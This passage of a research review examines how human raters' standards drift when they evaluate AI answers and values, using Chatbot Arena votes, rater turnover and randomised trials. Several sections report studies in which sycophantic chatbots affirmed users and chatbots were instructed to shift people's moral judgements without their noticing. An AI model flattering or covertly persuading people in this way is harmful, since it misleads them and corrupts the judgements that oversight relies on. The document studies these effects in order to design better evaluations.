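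Results from Fradkin and colleagues allow another rough check. They place prompts on numerical scales, and a rise of one standard deviation on the most important scale makes voters more willing to reject both answers by 0.15 logits, regardless of what the answers are like. The rise from 15.5% to 23.3% in the fourteen pairs is about 0.5 logits, so the average prompt would have had to move by more than three standard deviations to produce it. That seems implausible, though the 0.15 estimate leaves out any effect of harder prompts leading to worse answers.

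A company can also change how it runs a model without changing the model itself, for example by adding hidden instructions or limiting the length of answers. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this by testing whether the length of each model's answers stayed stable. Only 8 of the 40 models they checked passed. Answers from Llama 3 70B grew by 5.9% a month, and those from Claude 3 Opus shrank by 3.2%. When both models in a pair passed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.16 points a month, about a third less than in the main estimate. Changes in how companies ran the models may therefore explain part of the trend, although these pairs also come from a different mix of models and months.

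The layout of the voting page changed too. The public code has 56 revisions to that page during the period, eleven of them large. Verdicts shifted up or down by an average of 1.6 points around the large revisions, but they shifted just as much around dates when nothing important had changed. Fitting a separate level for each interval between revisions, most only a few days long, gave a trend of 1.03 points a month. This is the strictest test because it removes any sudden change at a revision, whatever its cause.

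Some of the rise was sudden. The rate of "both are bad" votes jumped by about 5 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024, and by nearly 9 points on 7 August 2024, when another OpenAI model appeared and daily traffic grew by almost a third. Gradual adaptation doesn't produce jumps like these. A launch may bring in visitors who judge differently or ask different things, or it may raise everyone's expectations at once. But the two jumps can't explain the whole rise, because the rate had already risen by 6.5 points before 2024 began, and leaving out the last week lowers the trend only to 1.56.

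The trend was positive in all 28 versions of the analysis, ranging from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month, and statistically significant in all but one. Rater drift is the most likely explanation for much of the rise, but the exact size of the drift is uncertain.

### Returning voters and newcomers

Chen and colleagues used the coded identifier attached to each vote to test whether strict voters had simply replaced lenient ones. If so, each person's own verdicts would have stayed the same. Among 24,508 identifiers with votes spanning at least a month, "both are bad" rose by 1.90 points a month within the same identifier. The rise was 2.30 points a month in a smaller group of identifiers with votes on the same pair of models more than a month apart.

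Newcomers also became harsher. Among identifiers' first recorded votes, the share that were "both are bad" rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. A newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to vote "both are bad" on the same pair than a newcomer in May 2023. Experience on the site also seemed to matter. In any given month, votes from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 points more likely to be "both are bad".

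The identifiers come from network addresses, which is a problem for both results. Because one person may vote from several addresses, some "first votes" come from experienced users. A university or a family may also share one address, so some apparent changes of mind come from two different people.

Still, shared addresses probably can't explain the whole rise within identifiers. If nobody changed their standard and a new person used each address every month, votes from each address would become harsher only as fast as newcomers' votes do, at 1.25 points a month, and more slowly if some people stayed. The observed rate was 1.90, or 1.50 after adjusting for the number of earlier votes. This evidence is only suggestive, because the argument assumes that new people at an old address resemble other newcomers and compares estimates from different sets of votes.

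Both changes matter for a panel that judges AI values. If individual raters become harsher, an evaluator who keeps the same members will still see drift. Replacing them with people who have never rated AI answers doesn't restore the original standard either, because the newcomers already have a stricter one when they join.

### A standard set by the whole category

Chen and colleagues explain the rise with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. According to the theory, people judge something against a reference level that combines all the similar things they have experienced. If AI answers generally improve, the reference level rises and an unchanged answer seems worse.

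In a simple version, the reference level is the average quality of all the answers a person has seen. Someone who has seen 100 answers with an average quality of 5 will find an answer of 6 better than usual. After another 100 answers with an average of 7, the reference level is 6, and the same answer seems ordinary. One more answer, even a 9, raises the reference level by only 0.015.

The theory predicts that standards change slowly and that any single answer has little effect, which fits the Arena results. Because the site chooses the models, Chen and colleagues could test whether voters were harsher just after seeing a strong one. They weren't, and in one version of the test they were slightly milder. In the laboratory, however, people changed which proposals they judged unethical within a single session as the mix of proposals changed. Standards may shift both within a session and over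 months. If so, keeping the mix of answers steady in each batch would control only the faster shift.

Adaptation also explains why newcomers arrive with higher standards, since many have used other chatbots. But the evidence for it is indirect. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line (its correlation with the date was 0.99), so we can't use the votes to separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew steadily in those months, such as irritation with a familiar AI style. Nobody recorded which other chatbots the voters had used. Trials that control people's exposure to AI can test adaptation more directly.

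Higher expectations can also raise ratings. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people who expected more from a particular model rated it higher, even after using it. Hearing good things about one model may therefore raise its ratings, while coming to expect more from all models may lower them.

The votes also can't show why voters changed. They may have noticed the same flaws as before but tolerated fewer of them, or they may have read more closely and noticed more flaws. Either would produce more "both are bad" votes. The difference matters when evaluating AI values because closer reading improves the panel, which then misses fewer deceptive answers. Chen and colleagues suggest testing the two explanations with answers that contain known flaws. People are reading more closely if they find more of the flaws than before, and have become less tolerant if they find the same ones but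 reject more answers.

### Correcting one model with votes on the others

Eighteen unchanged models each had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For 17 of them, "both are bad" votes became significantly more common in the model's own battles, so a company tracking just one of those models would probably have concluded that it was getting worse.

To correct for this, Chen and colleagues estimated how much harsher verdicts had become each month, doing this separately for each model and using all the frozen pairs that didn't include it. They then subtracted these estimates from the model's own results. For example, if the rejection rate in one model's battles rises from 15% to 23% while the rate for the other pairs rises by 7 points, the corrected rise is 1 point.

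The correction cut the average trend from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise afterwards, and one had a significant fall. The month-effect estimates excluded the model being corrected, so the method didn't simply subtract a model's trend from itself.

The success of the correction doesn't prove that the voters caused the drift. Harder prompts or a new page layout would also affect all the models, and the month effects would remove those changes too. That helps an evaluator who only wants to know whether one model has become better or worse, but because the month effects mix several causes, they don't show whether people's standards have changed.

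The correction also assumes that every model's rate shifts by about the same number of points. This held fairly well on Arena, where the trend was 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs, 1.76 for the middle third and 1.75 for the strongest. The assumption can't hold for a model that voters hardly ever reject, or for one they nearly always reject.

Chen and colleagues point out that frozen models are a looser anchor than stored answers, because they face new prompts each month. But their answers to those prompts are also new, so voters can't recognise them. An evaluator could therefore use both kinds of anchor.

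The reference models have to stay in service. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena had silently retired 205 models, and argues that retirements and changes in the mix of prompts can distort its rankings. A long-running evaluation should use several reference models with published weights, since a company can withdraw a model that only it can run.

### Arena after August 2024

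Later figures suggest that the models have since improved faster than voters' standards have risen. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), an account of a talk by Arena's Peter Gostev, reports how often voters chose "both are bad" in battles between the top 25 models of the time. The rate was about 17–20% before the first reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) appeared, about 12% afterwards, and most recently about 9%. For software tasks that Arena classes as expert work, the rate fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

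So the balance Chen and colleagues observed between rising standards and better models didn't last among the strongest ones. These figures can't show whether standards kept rising, because the models also changed. If standards did keep rising, the models have improved by more than the raw decline suggests. Gostev believes both prompts and expectations have shifted.

Researchers could repeat the test on more recent votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) lists two public releases that include the full answers, one with 106,134 votes from June to August 2024 and one with 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. Fradkin and colleagues pooled the two to study people's tastes, not to test for change between the releases. With the full text, researchers could compare verdicts on similar prompts and have people rate some of the old answers again.

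LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that a new interface launched on 27 May 2025, partway through the period covered by the 2025 votes. It lets visitors continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that receive an earlier answer as context. An analyst would do best to use only the first vote in each conversation. These first votes make up about 70% of the total.

The share of prompts labelled as tests of instruction following dropped, largely because Arena had switched to a different AI model to assign the labels. An analyst who adjusted for that category without knowing about the switch would be using a measure that had itself drifted.

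LMArena also holds one frozen model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points whenever it recalculates the scores. This fixes the position of the scale but doesn't measure how acceptable voters find the model's answers. Mixtral would keep its 1,114 points even if voters came to reject nearly everything it wrote.

### What carries over to judgements of values

Most Arena votes are not moral judgements. A voter may press "both are bad" because the code doesn't run or the joke isn't funny. According to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), preference-based evaluations reward apparent helpfulness and only weakly constrain honesty, correctness and safety.

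Fradkin and colleagues found a similar weakness with accuracy. They had an AI model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how much voters cared about it. Accuracy mattered more than any other feature, yet a typical voter would choose a perfect answer over an otherwise identical one with a score of 7 only 57% of the time. An answer that was one standard deviation longer would win 60% of the time. About 16% of voters seemed to give accuracy no weight at all, though some of this may reflect mistakes by the AI judge. A stable ranking on Arena is therefore weak evidence that people's views about honesty are stable.

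Arena comes closest to testing values when a model refuses a risky request, because one voter may find the refusal prudent and another may find it preachy. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena votes to study how people respond to refusals. In the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, about 63,000 votes involved an answer flagged as a refusal, and their figures imply that voters rejected both answers in roughly a quarter of these cases. Excluding the votes involving refusals left the trend at 1.60 points a month, so growing impatience with refusals wasn't the main cause of the drift. Researchers could use the same log to check whether voters became more or less tolerant of refusals, which would be more relevant to a values panel than the overall trend.

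Ratings of values could well drift in the same way as Arena's votes. If chatbots become more candid, people may start to object to evasions they once accepted. But moral standards also respond to influences that have little to do with the quality of AI answers, such as a scandal or a new law. Those standards could become more lenient as easily as stricter, so an evaluator shouldn't use Arena's 1.7 points a month as a correction.

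The stability of comparisons may carry over less well to evaluations of values. On Arena, the better answer to a programming question is often better by almost any standard. Moral comparisons more often involve a trade-off, such as between honesty and kindness, so a change in people's priorities is more likely to reverse the result.

### Reporting a fixed standard and a current one

Chen and colleagues recommend that platforms record which answer in every pair is better and whether each is acceptable. Arena's four buttons don't allow this, because a voter who rejects both answers can't say which was less bad, and a voter who picks a winner can't say whether the other answer was also acceptable.

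They also recommend publishing two versions of any absolute measure. The current version is the raw result, and the fixed-standard version subtracts the drift in the frozen reference models' scores.

| | Rejected in year 1 | Rejected in year 2 | Year 2 by the year 1 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference models | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| Newest models | 18% | 16% | 8% |

In this invented example, 16% of the newest models' answers fail by people's current standard, only slightly fewer than the 18% that failed a year earlier. By the first year's standard, the failure rate has fallen by more than half, to 8%. A company deciding whether people will accept its product today needs the 16% figure, while a researcher studying whether models have improved needs the 8%. Chen and colleagues argue against removing all drift, since people's needs may really have grown.

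Subtracting points can give impossible results, such as a corrected rate of −4% for a model with a rejection rate of 4% in year 2. Correcting the odds instead avoids this. The reference models' odds of rejection rose from 0.25 to 0.39, a factor of about 1.56, so the evaluator divides each model's year 2 odds by 1.56. The 4% then becomes 2.6%, and the newest models' 16% becomes 11%, compared with 8% by subtraction. The choice of method matters most for models much better or worse than the reference set, so the evaluator should state which one they used.

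The same problem affects training data. Developers train models on human verdicts such as "acceptable", and an answer that passed in 2023 might have failed in 2024. If a developer pools labels from both years, the model learns from a mixture of two standards. Dating each label lets the developer choose which standard to use, which is partly a moral choice when the questions are about values.

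## How a month of AI use changes people's ratings

A randomised trial can test how familiarity with AI affects ratings, because researchers decide who talks to which model and for how long. Chatbot Arena's votes couldn't show whether using AI had made the voters harsher.

### A model with adjustable warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 1,996 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used Llama 3.1 70B, set to one of five levels of warmth. At the warm end it joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship, while at the cold end it was formal and distant.

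The researchers set the warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. They trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Adding the vector made the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. At one layer of the model, the calculation was

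adjusted activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants couldn't easily undo this by asking for a different manner. In simulated attempts, at a somewhat stronger setting than the trial used, the model's warmth score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Models that had only written instructions to be warm or cold moved by about 4 points.

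Each participant's model was therefore nearly frozen. Half the participants had a version that remembered earlier conversations, but memory did not affect their ratings. After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the model was from 0 to 100, producing 37,556 ratings of each quality.

### Engagement moved and helpfulness didn't

Participants rated the warm models about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation and 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. The warm models' ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3.2 points over the month, while the cold models' rose by 0.19 points a session, or about 3.6. Kirk and colleagues describe the warm models losing appeal in the same way on likeability, where they led by 5.4 points on average.

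A panel split evenly between warm and cold models would have shown almost no change in its average engagement rating. Correcting with the wrong anchor would have been worse than not correcting. The starting levels in this example are invented, but the changes come from the trial.

| Engagement rating | Session 1 | Session 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm model | 71.0 | 67.8 | −3.2 |
| Cold model, used as the anchor | 60.0 | 63.6 | +3.6 |

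The anchor's rise suggests that the panel has become 3.6 points milder, so the evaluator subtracts 3.6 from the warm model's change and reports that the model got 6.8 points worse, even though it hadn't changed.

Over the month, helpfulness ratings for warm and cold models differed by only 0.2 points, and that difference didn't change significantly. Familiarity changed how much people enjoyed a warm manner, but not how useful they found it. An evaluator who estimated drift from engagement ratings and applied it to helpfulness would wrongly add 3.2 points to the warm model's score. A values panel could have the same problem if its members tire of a sympathetic tone but judge dangerous advice as they did before. The panel needs anchor scores for every quality it reports, and an overall score that combines several qualities will drift by some mix of their separate drifts.

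Helpfulness ratings were stable only in the comparison between warm and cold. Participants discussed either personal matters or British policy, and helpfulness ratings for the personal conversations fell by 0.28 points a session relative to those for the policy conversations, or about 5 points over the month. This decline may be due to changes in the conversations rather than rater drift. The model stayed the same, but people chose each day's topic from a menu of 25 and may have started with the problems that mattered most to them.

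### Ratings and attitudes in three later trials

Three trials published in 2026 also followed people through repeated conversations with AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed data from 1,364. Over three weeks, participants in three of the groups had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. A fourth group had none.

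In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI for five days. The AI had access to either their earlier sessions, a profile from a questionnaire, or no information about them.

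Only the middle column of this table shows ratings of an AI's behaviour. The last column shows what people want from AI or think is acceptable, which can change even if they would still give the same answer the same score.

| Trial | Ratings of the AI | Attitudes and habits |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, 3 weeks | Feeling understood rose slightly; other ratings flat or slightly down | Affirmed group more inclined to ask AI for advice, less satisfied with social life |
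| Shi and colleagues, 4 weeks | No repeated rating reported | Share choosing AI for personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9% |
| Akbulut and colleagues, 5 days | Competence and usefulness up 0.14 points a session; appropriateness unchanged | More accepting of AI as a friend or confidant |

People who talked to the affirming or the neutral AI came to feel more understood. In the British trial, a similar measure fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. The two trials differed in country, model and topics, so it's impossible to tell which difference mattered.

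The rise in usefulness ratings over five days occurred in all three groups, including the one whose AI started afresh each day. Some of the rise may have come from users learning what to tell the AI. If that gets them better answers, the higher ratings are deserved. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), people who used a companion AI for two weeks wrote 3% to 4% less each day, while their average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 to 5.14. An AI with memory may also improve as it learns about the user.

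Ratings of appropriateness, the closest of these measures to what a values panel judges, didn't change. But by the end, the same participants agreed 0.74 points more strongly that people may share intimate information with AI. They had relaxed a general rule about AI without becoming more lenient about the replies they rated, at least within five days. No group went without AI, so being asked the same questions twice may explain part of the change.

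In the trial of sycophantic AI, participants who used the affirming AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues link this difference to the affirmed group feeling nearly as well understood by the AI as by the people they knew. If AI use can make a friend's sympathy seem inadequate, it might also lower the scores raters give to human-written answers, which some evaluations use as a baseline.

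In the ChatGPT trial, the preference for confiding in AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics, and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who could talk about anything. It went from 20.2% to 19.0% among those assigned impersonal topics, so daily use alone wasn't enough to raise the preference.

That is a change in habit, but separate experiments by the same team suggest it could affect ratings. Participants said whether they wanted to confide in a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Among those assigned to the AI, people who had wanted it found it more empathetic than people who had wanted a human. An automated check found no difference in empathy between the AI's messages to the two groups. Raters who come to prefer AI might therefore score the same replies higher. No one has tested that last step, because participants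 arrived with their preferences and may have differed in other ways.

### Moral judgements after talking to AI

In two experiments, conversation with AI changed people's moral judgements, and the change was still there two weeks later.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged twenty moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o and judged them again. One version argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever would produce the best overall result. Two weeks after that, participants judged the dilemmas a third time, again alone.

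In half the dilemmas a harmful act brings a large benefit, and in the other half the benefit is too small to justify the harm. Comparing a person's answers across the two halves gives one score for following rules and another for weighing consequences. Each AI raised its users' scores for the approach that matched its principles.

| Difference between the two groups, in standard deviations | Just after the conversations | Two weeks later |
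|---|---|---|
| Following rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Weighing consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The abstract's phrase "only slight decay" seems to understate the change, since one gap shrank by about 40% and the other by about 25%, though both remained large. The dilemmas never changed, so they worked like anchors, and the shift is rater drift caused by an AI. But participants had discussed those dilemmas, so some may have remembered the conclusion they reached without changing their principles. A second experiment with 274 people, including a group that didn't talk to an AI, also asked about public policies that hadn't come up in the conversations. The AI that argued from rules seemed to make people more negative about these policies through its effect on their rule-following score. That experiment had no later follow-up, so nobody knows whether the wider effect lasts.

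In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate misdeeds, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale of immorality. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. Among the 47 people who came back after about two weeks, the high ratings went from 7.48 to 6.98 just after the conversation and to 6.81 at follow-up. The low ratings, which only about half the participants had given, went from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67.

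Both changes are towards the middle of the scale, which could be regression to the mean, since extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate something twice. Ratings of the misdeeds in the control conversations stayed at about 5.4, but their average started near the middle, so regression would have changed it little. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation. Because so few people took part, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

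Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so a panel member might not notice being influenced. Here too, closely related ratings changed differently, with ratings of how severely to punish the misdeeds changing much less consistently than ratings of immorality.

The chatbots in both experiments had instructions to push people in a particular direction. Everyday chatbots may push less, or in directions that cancel out, but people use them for years instead of an afternoon.

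### Judges who learn from what they judge

These findings mean that evaluations of AI values are partly circular. Panel members use AI systems that influence what they find normal or right, and then judge those systems or their successors. An essay examiner's standard can drift too, but examiners don't regularly consult the pupils they grade.

Suppose people have an ideal level of warmth, and a model's score is 10 minus its distance from that ideal. The models they use have a warmth of 5, and each year the ideal moves a fifth of the way towards it:

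next year's ideal = this year's ideal + 0.2 × (5 − this year's ideal)

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ideal warmth | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| Score of a current model (warmth 5) | 8.0 | 8.4 | +0.4 |
| Score of an old, colder anchor (warmth 2) | 9.0 | 8.6 | −0.4 |

The current model hasn't changed, but its score rises by 0.4 points because people have got used to it. The anchor's score falls by 0.4, so the evaluator wrongly concludes that the panel has become harsher and credits the model with a gain of 0.8. To see that the model hasn't improved, the evaluator would need an anchor about as warm as the current model.

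Real ratings can also fall over time. In the British trial, people found warm models less engaging as they got used to them, and Arena's voters became harder to please. Familiarity can make people accept a behaviour or grow bored with it, so an evaluator has to measure its effect on each quality separately.

The models people use are changing. Kirk and colleagues had an AI judge score 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Some evidence also suggests that people carry a standard from one AI to another. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 users of companion apps a plain new chatbot to talk to once a week. Users' views of their own companion predicted their views of the new chatbot, and the two sets of views grew more alike from the third week. However, the new chatbot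 could draw on earlier conversations, so it may have become more like a companion itself.

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences by having people choose between pairs of answers, training a second model to predict those choices, and then training the chatbot to score well with that second model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that this method treats disagreement between raters as noise around a fixed preference. If using an earlier chatbot has changed what raters prefer, the next one is trained on preferences that the earlier one helped to form. Short trials may also favour flattery. When 500 people in the sycophancy study briefly tried three AIs, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the one that affirmed their views.

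### Panels of people who rarely use AI

The obvious remedy is to recruit people whom AI has had little chance to influence, but they are hard to find among the online crowdworkers evaluators usually recruit. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 5% of American online crowdworkers had never used a chat model, while 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. Some of the 66% will have used another chatbot, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. Finding 100 crowdworkers who had never used a chat model would mean screening about 2,000.

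Recruiting non-users from the general public is easier, but there are fewer of them each year. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a survey by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, in which 49% of adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. The share of non-users fell from 67% to 51%, a drop of about a quarter. At that rate, a panel of 100 non-users would have 76 non-users left after two years and about 50 after five. The decline may slow. *Pew finds privacy and accuracy concerns keep many adults off AI chatbots* (2026) describes a later Pew analysis in which most non-users didn't expect to try a chatbot in the next year, and 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason.

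Many people who don't use chatbots are still exposed to AI. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reports that 60% of American adults read AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Even if that includes all of the 49% who use chatbots, the other 11% make up at least a fifth of non-users. People unfamiliar with generative AI are much rarer than non-users. They were only 163 of the 1,503 people in a representative American survey from May 2025, described in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026).

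Rating AI answers also exposes panel members to AI. Five conversations were enough to relax people's views of what is acceptable with AI, so a non-user who rates a hundred AI answers a year won't remain a newcomer for long. The evaluator could use each person only once, but would then have to replace the whole panel every round.

Those who remain non-users are also unlike the public. In a survey by Zhou and colleagues, people who rarely or never used chat models tended to have less education and to live outside cities, and more of them were women. They were over four times as likely as regular users to put physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. Weighting the panel by education, sex and location would correct only part of this. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) analysed an American survey from August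 2024 and found that users expected better outcomes from AI than non-users did, even after adjusting for age, education, income and politics. A single survey can't show whether using AI makes people optimistic or optimists are quicker to use it.

It isn't clear that inexperienced raters are better judges. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that frequent users accurately detect AI-written text, so they may also recognise a stock compliment that a newcomer would take as sincere. But in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who liked AI less were more accurate at checking AI-generated labels, because they let fewer errors through. A panel of sceptical newcomers might therefore miss stock compliments but catch other faults.

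Non-users would be a more useful comparison group. Suppose users' scores for a set of stored answers fall by 0.5 points in a year and non-users' scores fall by 0.3. Events that affected both groups, such as a scandal in the news, might explain 0.3 of the users' fall, and using AI might explain the other 0.2. But the groups differ in many other ways, so a randomized trial would be more convincing. The evaluator could recruit non-users who are willing to start, give a random half of them a chatbot for several months, and have everyone rate the same stored answers before and after. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about 250 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points.

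## The changing pools of people who rate AI safety and values

Many people who rate AI answers for safety and values do so only briefly. Some are members of the public who take part in a single study. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes one dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and another in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged whether texts were offensive. Researchers often recruit such people online. In a 2026 conference talk, *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations*, the recruitment firm Prolific put its pool at over 200,000 verified participants in 45 countries.

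AI companies also use contractors from staffing agencies and data firms. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* quotes a Guardian report that thousands of people rate and moderate the output of Google's AI products through one such agency, GlobalLogic. For harder questions, companies and researchers use specialists such as doctors or psychologists.

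Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish contrast data firms with testing companies, which train very large pools of raters to score exams. Many of those raters make a career of the work. Data firms tend to recruit people for temporary projects, and their pools can be small, so a few unusual raters can shift the labels.

### Layoffs and cancelled projects

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, dismissed at least 500 of its annotators in September 2025. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports that this cut the team from 1,500 to about 1,000. The cuts fell on generalists, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, while xAI said it would make its team of specialists ten times as large, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*.

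Specialists may well apply a different standard, as professional translators did when they noticed subtle errors that crowdworkers had accepted. To measure how much the switch changed its ratings, xAI would need answers that both groups rated before the generalists left.

Google laid off more than 200 contractors who worked on its Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*. Many of these raters had advanced degrees, and their work included editing and testing the chatbot's responses, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Some heard that their project was winding down, but others thought they were laid off because they had complained about pay and conditions. If they are right, the layoffs didn't remove raters at random, and the raters who left may also have been more willing to criticize the chatbot's answers.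 One laid-off contractor had joined in March 2024 and lost access about 17 months later, on 15 August 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Lays Off Over 200 Contractors Working On Gemini And AI Overviews*.

Other raters work for much shorter periods. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article in Chinese, describes a former journalist who joined a project at Mercor, a firm that sells training data. Several hundred people on the project were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging them. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone it had been cancelled. Mercor then offered her work rating chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions, with an induction 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Mercor says about 30,000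 professionals work on its platform each week.

These cases don't show how long workers stay on average, and much of the work produces training data instead of evaluation scores. But an evaluator who relies on contractors can't count on having the same people next year.

### Raters who use AI to answer

A panel can also change without anyone leaving if its members start using chatbots to do their work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that several contractors who reviewed ChatGPT prompts lost their jobs after using AI tools, and that agencies with more than 10,000 contractors audit their staff for such use. The article is evidence that this happens, but it doesn't show how common it is.

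Suppose people give a set of answers an average of 7.0 and a popular chatbot gives them 8.0. If raters submit the chatbot's scores as their own for 10% of ratings in year 1 and 30% in year 2, the panel's mean rises from 7.1 to 7.3. Hiding anchors (answers that are rated again each year) among the new answers would reveal this rise, because raters would paste the anchors into the chatbot too. But using the anchors to correct the scores would fail if the chatbot inflated scores more for the new answers than for the anchors, for example because the new ones sound more like its own.

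AI use could also make a panel look more reliable. In the hate-speech comparison, AI models agreed with each other more than people did, so raters who consult similar chatbots would probably agree more too. An evaluator should therefore investigate a jump in agreement before treating it as an improvement. One check is to have the main chatbots score the anchors, then look for raters whose scores match one chatbot's much more closely than they match other people's.

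### What one new annotator can do

*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much replacing a single annotator can matter. Three annotators with relevant expertise read news articles and Reddit posts and decided whether each one stigmatised people with a mental health condition. Between the second and third rounds, a PhD student replaced one of the two psychology professors.

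| Share of texts with the same label | Round 2 (120 texts) | Round 3 (150 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| The two who stayed | 68% | 69% |
| First stayer and third annotator | 70% | 54% |
| Second stayer and third annotator | 85% | 55% |
| All three | 62% | 39% |

The new rater found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the two who had stayed found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The average across all three was 40.5%. If the new rater had found stigma at the average rate of the other two, the overall average would have been about 27%, so one change of staff added 13 percentage points.

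The labelling rates and pairwise agreement imply that the newcomer flagged between 85% and 95% of the texts that each rater who stayed flagged. The newcomer seems to have had much the same idea of stigma as the others but a lower threshold for flagging it.

The texts changed between rounds, and round 3 introduced a more explicit decision rule meant to make the labels more consistent. Either change could have affected the result, but the two raters who stayed agreed with each other as often as before, so the newcomer is the more likely cause. The team settled disagreements by discussion, so the lower threshold didn't pass straight into the final labels, whereas it would in an evaluation that simply averages its ratings.

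An even larger gap appears in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, the study of a stylistic habit in research papers. Besides the two main annotators, another researcher labelled 51 of the passages. Of the 50 that were readable, this person found 35 annoying, while the main annotators found 4 and 1. The main annotators were annoyed almost only by papers from 2026, but the extra annotator was annoyed about equally often by papers from 2019. With that person in charge of the labels, the study's main finding about readers would have disappeared. (The researchers left these labels out of their analysis.)

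### Splitting a change in the mean

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) argues that a fair comparison of two systems requires the same panel to rate both. Suppose instead that the membership changes: 100 people rate a set of stored answers in year 1, then 40 of them are replaced, and the new panel rates the same answers in year 2. An evaluator can at least work out how much of any change in the mean rating came from the 60 people who stayed.

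| | Share of panel | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 60% | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Leavers | 40% | 5.5 | |
| Joiners | 40% | | 6.3 |
| Whole panel | 100% | 5.8 | 6.0 |

The change in the mean is

0.6 × (5.8 − 6.0) + 0.4 × (6.3 − 5.5) = −0.12 + 0.32 = +0.20

The panel became milder, although the people who stayed became harsher.

The 0.32 reflects more than turnover, because the joiners gave their scores a year later than the leavers. Whatever made the stayers harsher may have affected the joiners before they arrived, as seems to have happened to newcomers on Chatbot Arena. Comparing people within the same year avoids this problem. The leavers scored 0.5 points below the stayers in year 1, and the joiners scored 0.5 above them in year 2. If everyone drifted by −0.2, turnover added 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4 points, for the same total of +0.2. This assumes that the leavers would have drifted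 like the stayers, which an evaluator could test by paying some of the leavers to rate the stored answers again.

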